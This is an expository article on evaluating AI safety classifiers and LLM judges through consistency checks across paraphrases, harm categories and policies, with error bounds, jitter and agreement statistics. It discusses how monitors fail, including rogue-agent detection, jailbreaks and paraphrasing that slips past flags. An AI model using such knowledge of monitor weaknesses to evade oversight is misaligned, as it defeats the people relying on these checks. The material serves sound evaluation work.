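# Logical consistency between related judgments as a test of AI safety classifiers

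## What safety classifiers output and why correct labels are scarce

A safety classifier is a model that judges whether a piece of content or an AI system's action is safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (language models that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line) run these classifiers alongside the main model. One classifier may screen a user's message before it reaches the chatbot, and another may screen the reply before it reaches the user. A classifier can also check the record of an agent's actions for unauthorised steps. When a classifier returns an unsafe verdict, the application can block the message, send it to a human reviewer, or just log it.

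Many safety classifiers take a single message as input. Others need the prompt together with the response, because the same prompt can lead to a refusal or a harmful answer, which should get opposite labels. Some also take a written policy that defines what counts as unsafe. The output is nearly always a verdict, often with a flag and a score for each category of harm, such as violence, hate or self-harm. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category.

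### Guard models, moderation services and LLM judges

A guard model is a language model, often a small one, trained to screen the prompts or responses of another model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes one that anyone can download and run. It reads the user's prompt and returns a safe or unsafe verdict, the main policy category involved, and a confidence for that category. Its successor, described in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), instead scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the other model's response. Larger developers also release guard models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026) describes one that accepts an image along with the text.

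A moderation service is a classifier that a company hosts and other developers call over the internet. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free one that takes text and images and returns scores for 13 categories. For an agent's content, the service covers the arguments the agent passes to its tools and the outputs they return.

An LLM judge is a general large language model that is given instructions instead of special training. *ForeSight* (2026), a paper on catching harmful replies early, uses a judge whose prompt is a few lines long. The prompt lists kinds of real-world harm and tells the judge to output a single line containing a 0 or a 1, with no category or score. A borderline reply gets a 1 only if it "materially enables concrete harm". Other judges read agents' actions instead of chat, as in *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents.

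These kinds overlap. The gpt-oss-safeguard models, which OpenAI released in October 2025, are trained as guard models but work much like LLM judges. They take a policy and some content, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that older classifiers are never given the policy and have to infer the boundary between allowed and prohibited content from thousands of examples that people have labelled.

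Whether a specialised classifier or a general model prompted as a judge works better depends on the task. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems of both kinds. On plainly harmful content, the best systems of each kind caught about the same share (93 to 96 percent), and the specialised ones were roughly five times as fast. The two kinds differed on jailbreaks, which are requests disguised with role play, odd encodings or other methods to get past a safeguard. When the disguised request was harmless, the median specialised system still flagged it 50.4 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for the median general model.

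### From scores to a verdict

Suppose a user posts a still from a war film to a discussion forum, and the forum sends it to OpenAI's moderation service. OpenAI's documentation shows the full output for such an image. The service scores the image 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and below 0.003 for each of the other eleven categories. It flags violence but not graphic violence, and its overall verdict is "flagged". A classifier flags a category when the score is above a cut-off called the threshold, so the threshold here must be below 0.86 for violence and at least 0.38 for graphic violence.

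The forum still has to decide what to do. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic block. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI Moderation* describes one way to do this. Its wrapper around the service rejects content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold that the application chooses, and it marks individual categories by the same rule. With a threshold of 0.5, the film still counts as violence only, but at 0.3 it also counts as graphic violence, with the same image and scores.

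So a verdict depends on both the model and a threshold that somebody chose. *HaloGuard 1.0* sets a separate threshold for every label, which lets it catch more in high-risk categories but also causes more false alarms. Thresholds can also become outdated. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the model behind its service, and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

### Accuracy, misses and false alarms

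Ground truth is the correct label of an item, whether or not anyone knows it. Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier's verdict matches the ground truth. A miss is an unsafe item that the classifier passes as safe, and a false alarm is a safe item that it flags. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other AI systems for misbehaviour, turns the two errors into rates:

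$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{misses}}{\text{all unsafe items}} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all safe items}}$$

Both denominators are counts based on correct labels, so the classifier's outputs alone are not enough to calculate either rate. The number of messages a classifier blocks is easy to track but is a poor substitute. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) points out that harmful messages the classifier misses are recorded as passed traffic, so they don't change the block count.

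Accuracy alone is misleading when harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier for those messages that never flagged anything would miss all of them and still be 99.95 percent accurate.

Rarity also makes each alert less likely to be correct. The best judge in *StepShield* caught 95.4 percent of rogue agent runs and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of harmless ones. Rogue runs made up 8.1 percent of the test set. At those rates, in 1,000 runs the judge would catch about 77 of the 81 rogue runs and wrongly flag about 51 of the 919 harmless ones, so only about 60 percent of its 128 alerts would be correct.

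*StepShield* treats 8.1 percent as a realistic rate, but the rate in OpenAI's estimate is far lower. Suppose a classifier with the same two error rates screened a million chat messages, 500 of which showed suicidal intent. It would catch about 477 of them and raise about 56,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right.

### Why ground truth is scarce

Because harmful messages are rare, labelled examples are also expensive to collect. Annotators would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen ChatGPT messages to find 100 with signs of suicidal intent. Developers therefore tend to find candidates with an existing classifier or have a language model write them, so the labelled set no longer resembles live traffic. In Waibl and colleagues' first trial, a small model from Mistral detected about 97 percent of harmful items, which looked suspicious because another Mistral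 model had written the synthetic ones. After a different model paraphrased those items, the small model's detection rate fell to 94 percent, while no other system's score changed materially.

Test items also need labels that people agree on, and agreement can be much lower on hard items. Two reviewers who checked 128 labels in the dataset behind *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) accepted 128 and 127 of them, but the sample was small, and checking an existing label is easier than assigning one. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) relabeled harder items. These were prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, to which an ensemble of classifiers had given a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Agreement between human annotators on these prompts was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.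 The new labels matched the dataset's original ones for only 72 percent of the prompts. That figure doesn't describe the dataset as a whole, but classifiers most need testing on hard cases. Specialists disagree too. OpenAI found that expert clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a model's response to a conversation about mental health was desirable.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several causes of such disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by labelling the whole conversation when the instructions ask about only the response. The policy may be vague. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote some. Annotators may also hold different values. Better instructions won't make them agree then, and a majority vote hides the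 minority's view.

Sandoval and Topcu note that there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models. They use a practical definition instead, in which a verdict is wrong when it conflicts with the written policy of whoever deploys the classifier. Judging correctness relative to a policy seems right, but someone has to apply a policy written in ordinary language to produce each label, and doing this for every live message is impractical.

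Another model can label the data instead of human annotators. Sandoval and Topcu used GPT-5-Nano as an LLM judge to label their data, and it agreed with human labels on about 92 percent of items in one dataset and 93 percent in another. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset of images and text, used three guard models to label requests and responses, and the models often disagreed. It labels an item safe or unsafe only when all three models agree, and sorts the rest into three intermediate levels.

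Disagreement of 7 or 8 percent matters because classifiers' error rates are often not much higher than that. The smaller version of HaloGuard 1.0 has a miss rate of 9.5 percent on public benchmarks. Its developers reviewed 1,420 of the model's apparent errors and judged, under their own policy, that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5 percent of them. They found wrong labels in 77 percent of the apparent misses but only 3 percent of the apparent false alarms. One of the mislabeled prompts was a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", which the benchmark counted as harmful. With the labels corrected, the miss rate fell to 3.1 percent.

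The lower miss rate is open to doubt because the developers were grading their own model. They also reviewed only its failures, so any item that the model and the benchmark both got wrong still counts as a success. Still, the correction is large, from about one missed harmful prompt in ten under the benchmark's labels to about one in thirty under the developers' labels.

One response is to test only on clear-cut items. Waibl and colleagues left borderline content out of their set of 1,400 prompts, and two authors approved every item. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the test provides little information about performance on the borderline cases where classifiers and people struggle.

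A correct label can also become wrong when a company changes its policy, and a classifier that learned the old policy from examples then needs retraining. OpenAI describes launching new models under stricter policies and adjusting those policies as it learns more about the risks. A classifier that accepts any written policy avoids the retraining, but testing it takes a fresh set of labels for each policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports such a test, which counts a model as accurate on an item only if it matches the answer key under all of several policies at once. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3 percent. Published results also become dated. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), a June 2026 note on the model behind the moderation service, still gives results on datasets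 that were available in September 2024.

### Relations between correct labels

We can know how the correct labels of related items or categories must relate without knowing the labels themselves. We call such a relation a constraint. Four kinds of constraint matter here.

- Implication: whatever belongs to one category also belongs to another. Graphic violence is violence, so an image that deserves the first flag deserves the second.
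- Exclusion: two labels cannot both be correct. The instructions for the guard model in *FlexGuard* (2026) require the category SAFE for any harmless response, and reserve the harm categories for unsafe ones. A response that comes back as both SAFE and violent has at least one wrong label.
- Invariance: a change that preserves meaning must leave the label unchanged. "How do I get into my neighbour's email account?" and "What's a way into the email account of the person next door?" deserve the same verdict, whatever it is.
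- Monotonicity: a change in one direction may move the verdict only one way. If one forum bans threats, and another bans threats and insults, then a post that breaks the first forum's rule must also break the second's.

A set of outputs that breaks a constraint is a violation. The output for the still from the film contains no violation, since the service flagged violence but not graphic violence. If it had flagged graphic violence but not violence, anyone could have spotted the problem without looking at the image. A program can run the same check on millions of live verdicts that no annotator will review. The remaining question is how much these relations can reveal about a classifier's errors when nobody knows the right answer.

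## What a contradiction proves and how contradictions are counted

When a classifier's outputs break a constraint, at least one of them is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) makes this argument about models that outperform people, for which no human could supply the correct answers. The argument works equally well where correct labels are just expensive or disputed.

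It needs two relations. P is a relation among inputs that a person can check, and Q is a relation that must then hold among the correct answers:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \implies Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Here the x's are inputs and the y's are their correct answers. If P holds for some inputs but the model's outputs for them don't satisfy Q, at least one output is wrong, because the correct answers do satisfy Q. We can tell this without knowing the correct answers.

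For example, to be consistent, anyone who gave Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. For a safety classifier, the input condition P might be "the second message is a paraphrase of the first" and the output condition Q "the two labels are equal". A check on harm categories uses a single image and compares its labels for graphic violence and for violence.

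The strength of the proof depends on how reliably Q follows from P. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that hold without exception, so that any violation of those rules is a real error. However, strict rules catch fewer errors than looser ones would.

In one experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, whether suspects should get bail. It answered yes, no or undecided. The correct answer is hard to establish, partly because nobody learns whether a suspect who stayed in jail would have reoffended. The researchers took the records of 1,560 real suspects and wrote ten variants of each. They made the criminal record clearly better or worse by switching the charge between a misdemeanor and a felony or changing the number of earlier crimes, and kept everything else the same. Under the monotonicity constraint, a worse record should never turn a refusal into an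 approval. The model violated this constraint in 78 of the 1,560 cases (5 percent).

Each of the 78 violations contains at least one wrong decision. Together they prove only that at least 78 of the model's roughly 17,000 decisions (1,560 suspects with eleven records each), or about 0.45 percent, were wrong. They don't show whether the other decisions were correct. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the violation rate was low because the records had so few features that the model could apply a simple rule, which they note need not be legally correct.

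The model is long out of date, but the design can also be used to test safety classifiers. A tester could take a message that a classifier judges unsafe, add a second threat to it, and check that the classifier still judges it unsafe.

### An older idea from software testing

Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed for ordinary programs in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). Software testers usually check a program's output against an oracle, which is whatever supplies the right answer. Often no oracle exists, or it takes too many resources to use. Testers call this the oracle problem, and *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) describes it as a serious restriction on ordinary testing methods. Safety classifiers have the same problem because ground truth is scarce.

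One of the 1998 examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network where every road runs both ways. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so a tester can run the program again with the ends swapped. If the distances differ, the program has a bug. The tester can also pick a point along the returned route and check that the distances of the two parts add up to the total. Chen and colleagues planted a mistake in the line of code that updates distances, and the swapped query was enough to catch it.

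Testers have since used the method on compilers, self-driving systems and question-answering models. A programmer who finds one violation in a compiler can look for the faulty line and fix it. A safety classifier has no such line, and everyone already expects it to make some mistakes, so finding a single violation adds little. Testers learn more by estimating how many errors a given number of violations implies.

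### The minimum number of errors

Take N pairs of related items, with no item in more than one pair. Let v be the share of pairs that break the constraint, and let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates on the first and second members of the pairs. Every violated pair contains at least one wrong label, so there are at least as many wrong labels as violated pairs:

$$e_1 N + e_2 N \ge vN \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_1 + e_2 \ge v$$

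If a classifier gives different verdicts on 60 of 1,000 pairs of paraphrases, then at least 60 of its 2,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of at least 3 percent.

Researchers have long used the same arithmetic to compare models. Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, showed that the rate at which two separately trained models disagree on unlabelled data gives a lower bound on their error. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, expressed the same relation as a limit on disagreement, which can range from zero to twice the models' error rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, extended the idea to mistakes that two models share.

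For an implication, it helps to list the possibilities. Graphic violence implies violence, so the correct labels for an image can be both, violence only, or neither. Comparing each possible output with those three options gives the number of labels that could be wrong:

| Flagged as graphic violence | Flagged as violence | Possible number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 1 or 2 |
| yes | yes | 0, 1 or 2 |
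| no | yes | 0 or 1 |
| no | no | 0, 1 or 2 |

Only the output in the top row, the violation, proves that at least one label is wrong. Both labels in that row are wrong if the image is violent but not graphic, so even the violated pairs may contain more errors than the bound includes.

With more than two versions of an item, the calculation changes slightly. Suppose a classifier judges ten paraphrases of one message and calls seven unsafe and three safe. All ten have the same correct label, so either the three are wrong or the seven are. The smaller group is the minimum number of errors:

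$$\text{errors} \ge \min(k,\; n-k)$$

where k of the n verdicts are "unsafe". It would be a mistake to count pairs here. There are 21 pairs of paraphrases with different verdicts (seven times three), but three wrong labels would explain them all. The same trap awaits anyone who compares one original with nine rewrites, because a single wrong label on the original can produce nine violations.

So far the constraint has been certain. In practice some "paraphrases" change the meaning, and then different verdicts may both be right. Suppose the constraint fails in a share f of the pairs. In the worst case every one of those pairs is among the violations, so only the remaining v − f are sure to contain an error:

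$$e_1 + e_2 \ge v - f$$

If 2 percent of the 1,000 pairs are not true paraphrases, as many as 20 of the 60 violations could involve no wrong label, and the minimum falls to 40 wrong labels. The minimum is zero once f, the share of pairs that are not true paraphrases, reaches v, the share of pairs with violations.

The value of f can be large enough to matter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had a language model reword a safety policy without changing its meaning, then tested whether LLM judges gave the same verdicts under both versions. Three annotators compared the versions on six points, including scope, exceptions and the level of risk that counts as a breach. They unanimously accepted 97 percent of the rewrites at the first attempt, and the model redid the rest until they passed. Without that check, subtracting an f of 3 percent would have halved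 a 6 percent violation rate.

An easier way to deal with f is to review only the violations and discard the false paraphrases. This means reading 60 pairs instead of 1,000, and it replaces a worst-case guess with a count. The reviewer should probably not see the verdicts, because someone who knows they differ may look for a difference in meaning to explain why.

The bound is exact for the pairs in the test, but applying it to live traffic introduces sampling error. If the 1,000 pairs are a random sample of that traffic, the 95 percent interval for the violation rate runs from about 4.5 to 7.5 percent, so the lower bound on the average error rate drops from 3 percent to about 2.3 percent.

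Testers often choose pairs where they expect to find violations, so the pairs are not a random sample. When Fluri and colleagues tested the chess program Leela, an evolutionary search for troublesome positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. They also tested a model that predicts human rights rulings. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact in a case rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact to which the model gave the most weight flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. Targeted search is good for finding errors, but the failure rate it produces doesn't apply to ordinary inputs.

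### What a violation leaves open

A contradiction alone doesn't show which judgment is wrong. If a service flags an image for graphic violence but not for violence, it has either missed violence or wrongly flagged graphic violence. The first error might be fixed by lowering the threshold for violence, and the second by raising the threshold for graphic violence. Someone has to look at the image or find other evidence to know which error occurred. Similarly, if a classifier gives one verdict on seven of ten paraphrases and the opposite verdict on the other three, the majority may be wrong.

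The violation rate also sets no upper limit on error. A classifier that calls everything safe has a violation rate of zero and a miss rate of 100 percent. It breaks no implication because it never flags the narrower category, it gives every paraphrase the same verdict as the original, and it never becomes more lenient under a stricter policy. Asking opposite questions doesn't reveal the errors either, since a judge that always answers "yes" to "Is this safe?" and "no" to "Is this unsafe?" is consistent.

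*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes the same limit in software testing, where a program that breaks no relation may still have faults. Among classifiers, the problem is worst for those trained to be consistent. Gorbett and colleagues point out that such a model rarely contradicts itself, however often it is wrong.

A partial remedy is to pair each test in which the verdict should stay the same with one in which it should change. Weng and colleagues do this for policies. A judge that ignored the written policy would pass any test that only rewords the policy, so they also replace a strict policy with a lenient one, which should turn some unsafe verdicts into safe ones. That judge fails the second test, and so does the classifier that calls everything safe.

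In practice, violation rates may be more informative about error than the bound guarantees. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events, then compared the forecasts with what happened. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. For some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation across models was above 0.9, while other checks gave little signal. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than random guessing, because including them would have strengthened the correlation. This is decent evidence that inconsistency and error go together among models that perform the same forecasting task reasonably well. It is weaker evidence about guard models, which can be consistent simply by flagging very little.

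### Cases where the constraint could have been broken

Published violation rates are hard to compare, partly because a rate depends heavily on the total that the violations are divided by. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of consistency and no standard way to measure it.

A classifier automatically satisfies the rule "if graphic violence, then violence" on any image it doesn't flag for graphic violence, such as a photo of a sandwich. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Because most traffic is harmless, a tester who counts these images can report a tiny violation rate for a classifier that breaks the rule nearly every time it applies. Suppose a service screens a million images, flags 1,000 for graphic violence, and fails to flag 300 of those for violence. It has broken the rule on 0.03 percent of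 all images, but on 30 percent of the images to which the rule applies.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, gave the two rates names:

$$\text{global} = \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{conditional} = \frac{\text{violations}}{\text{cases where the "if" part holds}}$$

If one sentence contradicts another, the second must also contradict the first. One study tested whether models that judge contradictions follow this rule. On 100,000 unlabelled sentence pairs, a version of the language model BERT broke the rule in 18.1 percent of all cases, and in 59.6 percent of the cases where it had predicted a contradiction in at least one direction.

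Li and colleagues recommend reporting both rates. A model can lower its global rate just by predicting fewer contradictions, and the conditional rate guards against that. But the conditional rate doesn't show how often the problem comes up, and only the global count gives the minimum number of errors in the whole data set.

The right denominator for a contradiction rate depends on the constraint. If two labels exclude each other, it is the number of items that received at least one of them. If one policy is stricter than another, it is the number of items that the classifier flagged under the lenient policy. The 5 percent in the bail experiment is a global rate, calculated over all suspects. A worse record can turn a refusal into an approval only for suspects whom the model first refused, so the rate among those suspects must be higher than 5 percent unless the model refused everyone.

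Two scores for equivalent inputs are almost never identical, so testers must decide how large a difference counts as a violation. That choice can greatly change the result. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 chess positions in ways that cannot affect who is winning. The chess engine Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases, but by more than 0.25 in only 0.6 percent.

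Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. By this measure, a gap of a given size matters more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. They count a violation only when it is at least as bad as giving an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening.

When a classifier uses a threshold, a small difference in scores can change the verdict even though a larger one doesn't. If the threshold is 0.5, paraphrases that score 0.49 and 0.51 get different verdicts, so one verdict must be wrong. Paraphrases that score 0.05 and 0.45 get the same verdict. Their larger gap suggests the score may be unreliable, but it doesn't prove that either verdict is wrong.

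### Random flips and missing verdicts

Many LLM judges give different verdicts when rerun on the same input. The rate at which this happens is the judge's jitter, and it can be high. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three language models choose the better of two chatbot conversations, running each prompt three times. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same answer all three times in only 61.3 percent of cases.

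Jitter makes paraphrase tests harder to interpret. If a judge changes its verdict after a rewording, the new words may have caused the change, or the judge might have changed its verdict anyway. Weng and colleagues separate the two by subtraction:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate after rewording} - \text{jitter}$$

Jitter is the probability that two runs of the same prompt give different verdicts. To estimate it, each prompt is run three times and the three pairs of verdicts are compared. The fraction of pairs that disagree is an unbiased estimate of jitter if the runs are independent. Using six runs instead of three changed the estimates by at most 0.4 percentage points.

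Subtracting jitter can reverse a ranking. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, GPT-5.4-mini changed about 7.9 percent of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 4.3 percent. But jitter was 6.8 percent for GPT-5.4-mini and only 0.7 percent for Claude Haiku. That leaves an excess of 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 3.6 points for Claude Haiku. Small tests aren't enough to establish such differences, since Weng and colleagues calculate that detecting an excess of 5 points over a jitter of 5 percent takes about 185 items, and an excess of 3 points takes 477.

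An excess of zero doesn't show that wording has no effect, though. Suppose a judge calls an item unsafe with probability p under the original policy and q under the reworded one. The flip rate minus the jitter is then

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - 2p(1-p) = (q-p)(1-2p)$$

If rewording an item raises the probability of a given verdict from 0.6 to 0.9, the verdict differs between the two wordings 42 percent of the time. But it differs between repeated runs of the original wording 48 percent of the time. Subtracting this jitter leaves an excess of minus 6 points, even though the rewording had a large effect. Negative values like this can cancel out positive ones from other items in the average. The subtraction works best for items on which the judge nearly always gives the same verdict under the original wording.

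Subtracting jitter is right when the tester wants to know whether wording influences the judge. It is unnecessary for the lower bound on error, because two different verdicts on equivalent inputs can't both be right, whatever caused the difference. Rerunning the identical input is the cleanest invariance test available, because the two inputs can't differ in meaning and f is therefore zero. Based on jitter alone, GPT-5.4-mini must have been wrong on at least 3.4 percent of the verdicts in that test. The figure would probably be lower on ordinary cases, because Weng and colleagues chose 30 percent of the items for being ambiguous.

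Testers should also run a judge at the settings its users will have. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, can inflate the measured inconsistency. But a low temperature doesn't guarantee stability, since Weng and colleagues measured all their jitter at temperature zero. Randomness also rarely explains all of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked forecasting models the same question four times, chance variation accounted for less than 20 percent of the large inconsistencies they had found between paraphrases.

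Low jitter does not show that a judge is accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports judges that give almost perfectly repeatable verdicts but strongly favour an answer because of its position in the prompt.

Sometimes a judge returns no usable verdict, for example because it breaks the required output format. When Weng and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, they dropped 55 of 300 items because they couldn't read the verdicts from the identical reruns. Three rewordings of each remaining item gave 735 comparisons, and in 153 of these the verdict under the reworded policy was unreadable. Leaving out those 153 gives an excess flip rate of 7.6 percent, while counting them all as flips gives 26.6 percent.

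They report both figures, which seems right. An unreadable output is not a wrong label, so it should not count towards the minimum number of errors. But an application still has to block or pass the message when it gets no verdict, and a developer who sees only the 7.6 percent figure would not know that the judge failed on a fifth of the reworded prompts.

### Agreement when one label dominates

Testers often report agreement (the share of pairs that receive the same verdict) rather than violations. Agreement can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that appears 95 percent of the time. Two judges who picked labels at random in those proportions would both pick the common label 90.25 percent of the time and both pick the rare one 0.25 percent of the time, so they would agree on 90.5 percent of items.

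Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{expected disagreement}}$$

Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as good. Alpha can handle any number of raters and missing verdicts, which kappa cannot, so it suits repeated runs and groups of paraphrases.

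The following table applies it to the earlier example of 60 label flips in 1,000 paraphrase pairs, using two imaginary classifiers. One rarely labels anything unsafe, and the other labels half of its inputs unsafe.

| | Rarely flags | Flags half |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe verdicts (of 2,000) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Pairs with different verdicts | 60 | 60 |
| Pairs with two unsafe verdicts | 20 | 470 |
| Pairs with two safe verdicts | 920 | 470 |
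| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Flips among pairs with any unsafe verdict | 75% | 11% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Minimum number of wrong labels | 60 | 60 |

The two classifiers have the same raw agreement and the same minimum number of errors. But when the first classifier flags a message, it usually passes the paraphrase, so its flags are nearly useless against anyone willing to reword a request. Both alpha and the flip rate among pairs with at least one unsafe verdict reflect this difference.

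Real judges show equally wide gaps between raw agreement and alpha. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLM judges assess the same responses in six languages. When judging the safety of responses to requests in areas such as regulated advice, Command-A gave verdicts that agreed across languages 98.67 percent of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5 had lower agreement, 80.04 percent, but a higher alpha, 0.58. GPT-4o-mini would rank first on raw agreement, at 100 percent, but its alpha is undefined. It gave every response the same verdict, so the expected disagreement was zero and the formula divides by zero.

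Alpha can mislead in the other direction. When nearly every verdict is "safe", a few flips can bring it close to zero, and it may vary widely between samples. *Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* (2026), which used a panel of language models to label arguments, reported this problem in texts where a few labels dominated. Those labels had the highest raw agreement but would have looked the least reliable by alpha alone.

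Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend reporting raw agreement and alpha together. For a test on pairs of paraphrases, it is even simpler to publish how many pairs had two safe labels, two unsafe labels or one of each, since readers can calculate every figure in the table above from those three counts.

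## Implication and exclusion between harm categories

A classifier that reports several harm categories at once can contradict itself in a single output. Testing for such contradictions requires a list of constraints between categories, but no paraphrases or repeated runs. Compiling that list is harder than it looks because a category's name can suggest a constraint that its definition doesn't support.

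### Constraints in OpenAI's categories

OpenAI's moderation service has six main categories: harassment, hate, illicit (advice on committing illicit acts, such as shoplifting), self-harm, sexual and violence. It also has seven subcategories, each named after its parent with a slash and a qualifier, as in "hate/threatening". Only some of the subcategories are defined so that anything in them also belongs to the parent, although the names suggest that all of them are.

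| Subcategory | Definition in brief | Implies the parent? |
|---|---|---|
| harassment/threatening | harassment that also includes violence or serious harm | Yes |
| hate/threatening | hateful content that also includes violence or serious harm towards the group | Yes |
| illicit/violent | the same content as illicit, plus references to violence or procuring a weapon | Yes |
| violence/graphic | death, violence or injury in graphic detail | Yes |
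| sexual/minors | sexual content that includes someone under 18 | Probably |
| self-harm/instructions | encouragement of self-harm, or instructions or advice for it | Mostly |
| self-harm/intent | the speaker is engaging in self-harm or intends to | No |

In the first four rows, the definition repeats the parent's conditions and adds another, so anything that meets it also meets the parent's definition.

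The sexual/minors category implies its parent category only if "sexual content" in its definition means content that falls under the parent category. That category covers content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and the promotion of sexual services. A court report on the abuse of a child isn't meant to arouse anyone, but in ordinary language it might still count as "sexual content" that includes a minor.

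The definitions of self-harm and self-harm/instructions both include encouragement, but only the subcategory's mentions instructions. Most readers would say that instructions promote self-harm, though a dry account of methods might not strictly promote, encourage or depict it.

The implication fails for self-harm/intent. A user who writes "I'm going to hurt myself tonight" expresses an intention. The parent category covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The message doesn't promote or encourage self-harm, and a stated plan is arguably not a depiction. A classifier that flags the subcategory but not the parent may therefore be right on both. An application that checks only the parent flag to find users in danger could miss this user.

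Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, made the same distinction for a different purpose. They sorted the category definitions of 17 taxonomies (sets of harm categories) by what each one describes. Of OpenAI's thirteen categories, they classed only self-harm/intent as describing the user's own situation. They classed the other twelve, including self-harm, as describing the content a model produces.

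The service's overall "flagged" verdict means that the content is potentially harmful, so content flagged in any category should also be flagged overall. This constraint may be trivial, though. If the service computes the verdict by checking whether any category flag is on, the two can never conflict, and a perfect result would provide no information about the model. The definitions allow an overall flag without a category flag, because content could be harmful in a way that no category covers.

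Some constraints link one main category to another, and these can disappear when the category definitions are reworded. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's original moderation model, whose violence category included threats. "I will kill you" therefore counted as violence, and a threat to kill members of a religious group belonged to both hate/threatening and violence. The current violence category covers content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury", and it is debatable whether a threat depicts any of these. A tester who still used the old constraint might report false violations.

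Abuse of a religious group can be both hate and harassment, because OpenAI's harassment category covers "any target". This is another pair of categories that can look mutually exclusive, since OpenAI notes that hateful content aimed at a non-protected group, such as chess players, is harassment.

### How vague definitions produce false violations

Inferring a constraint from category names instead of definitions can greatly inflate the violation rate. Suppose a service flags 1,000 messages for self-harm/intent and doesn't flag 200 of them for self-harm. A tester who assumed from the names that every self-harm/intent message also belongs in self-harm would report a violation rate of 20 percent. If reviewers then found that 150 of the 200 messages only state an intention, the outputs for those 150 could be correct under the definitions, and the rate would fall to 5 percent.

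Testers often have no definition to check. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories and couldn't classify 30 of them because the published descriptions gave too little detail. For 26 of these, they found only a name. These were the 13 categories of WildGuard, a widely used guard model, and 13 from Safe-Child-LLM, a child safety benchmark. Two careful testers could derive different constraints from the same names and report different violation rates for the same outputs.

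A category's name can mislead even when the category has a definition. KORA, another child-safety benchmark, defines its category "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability" as content that excuses or plays down such conditions. A classifier that leaves out a child's report of being hurt at home is therefore following the definition, although a reader might expect the category to include that report from its name.

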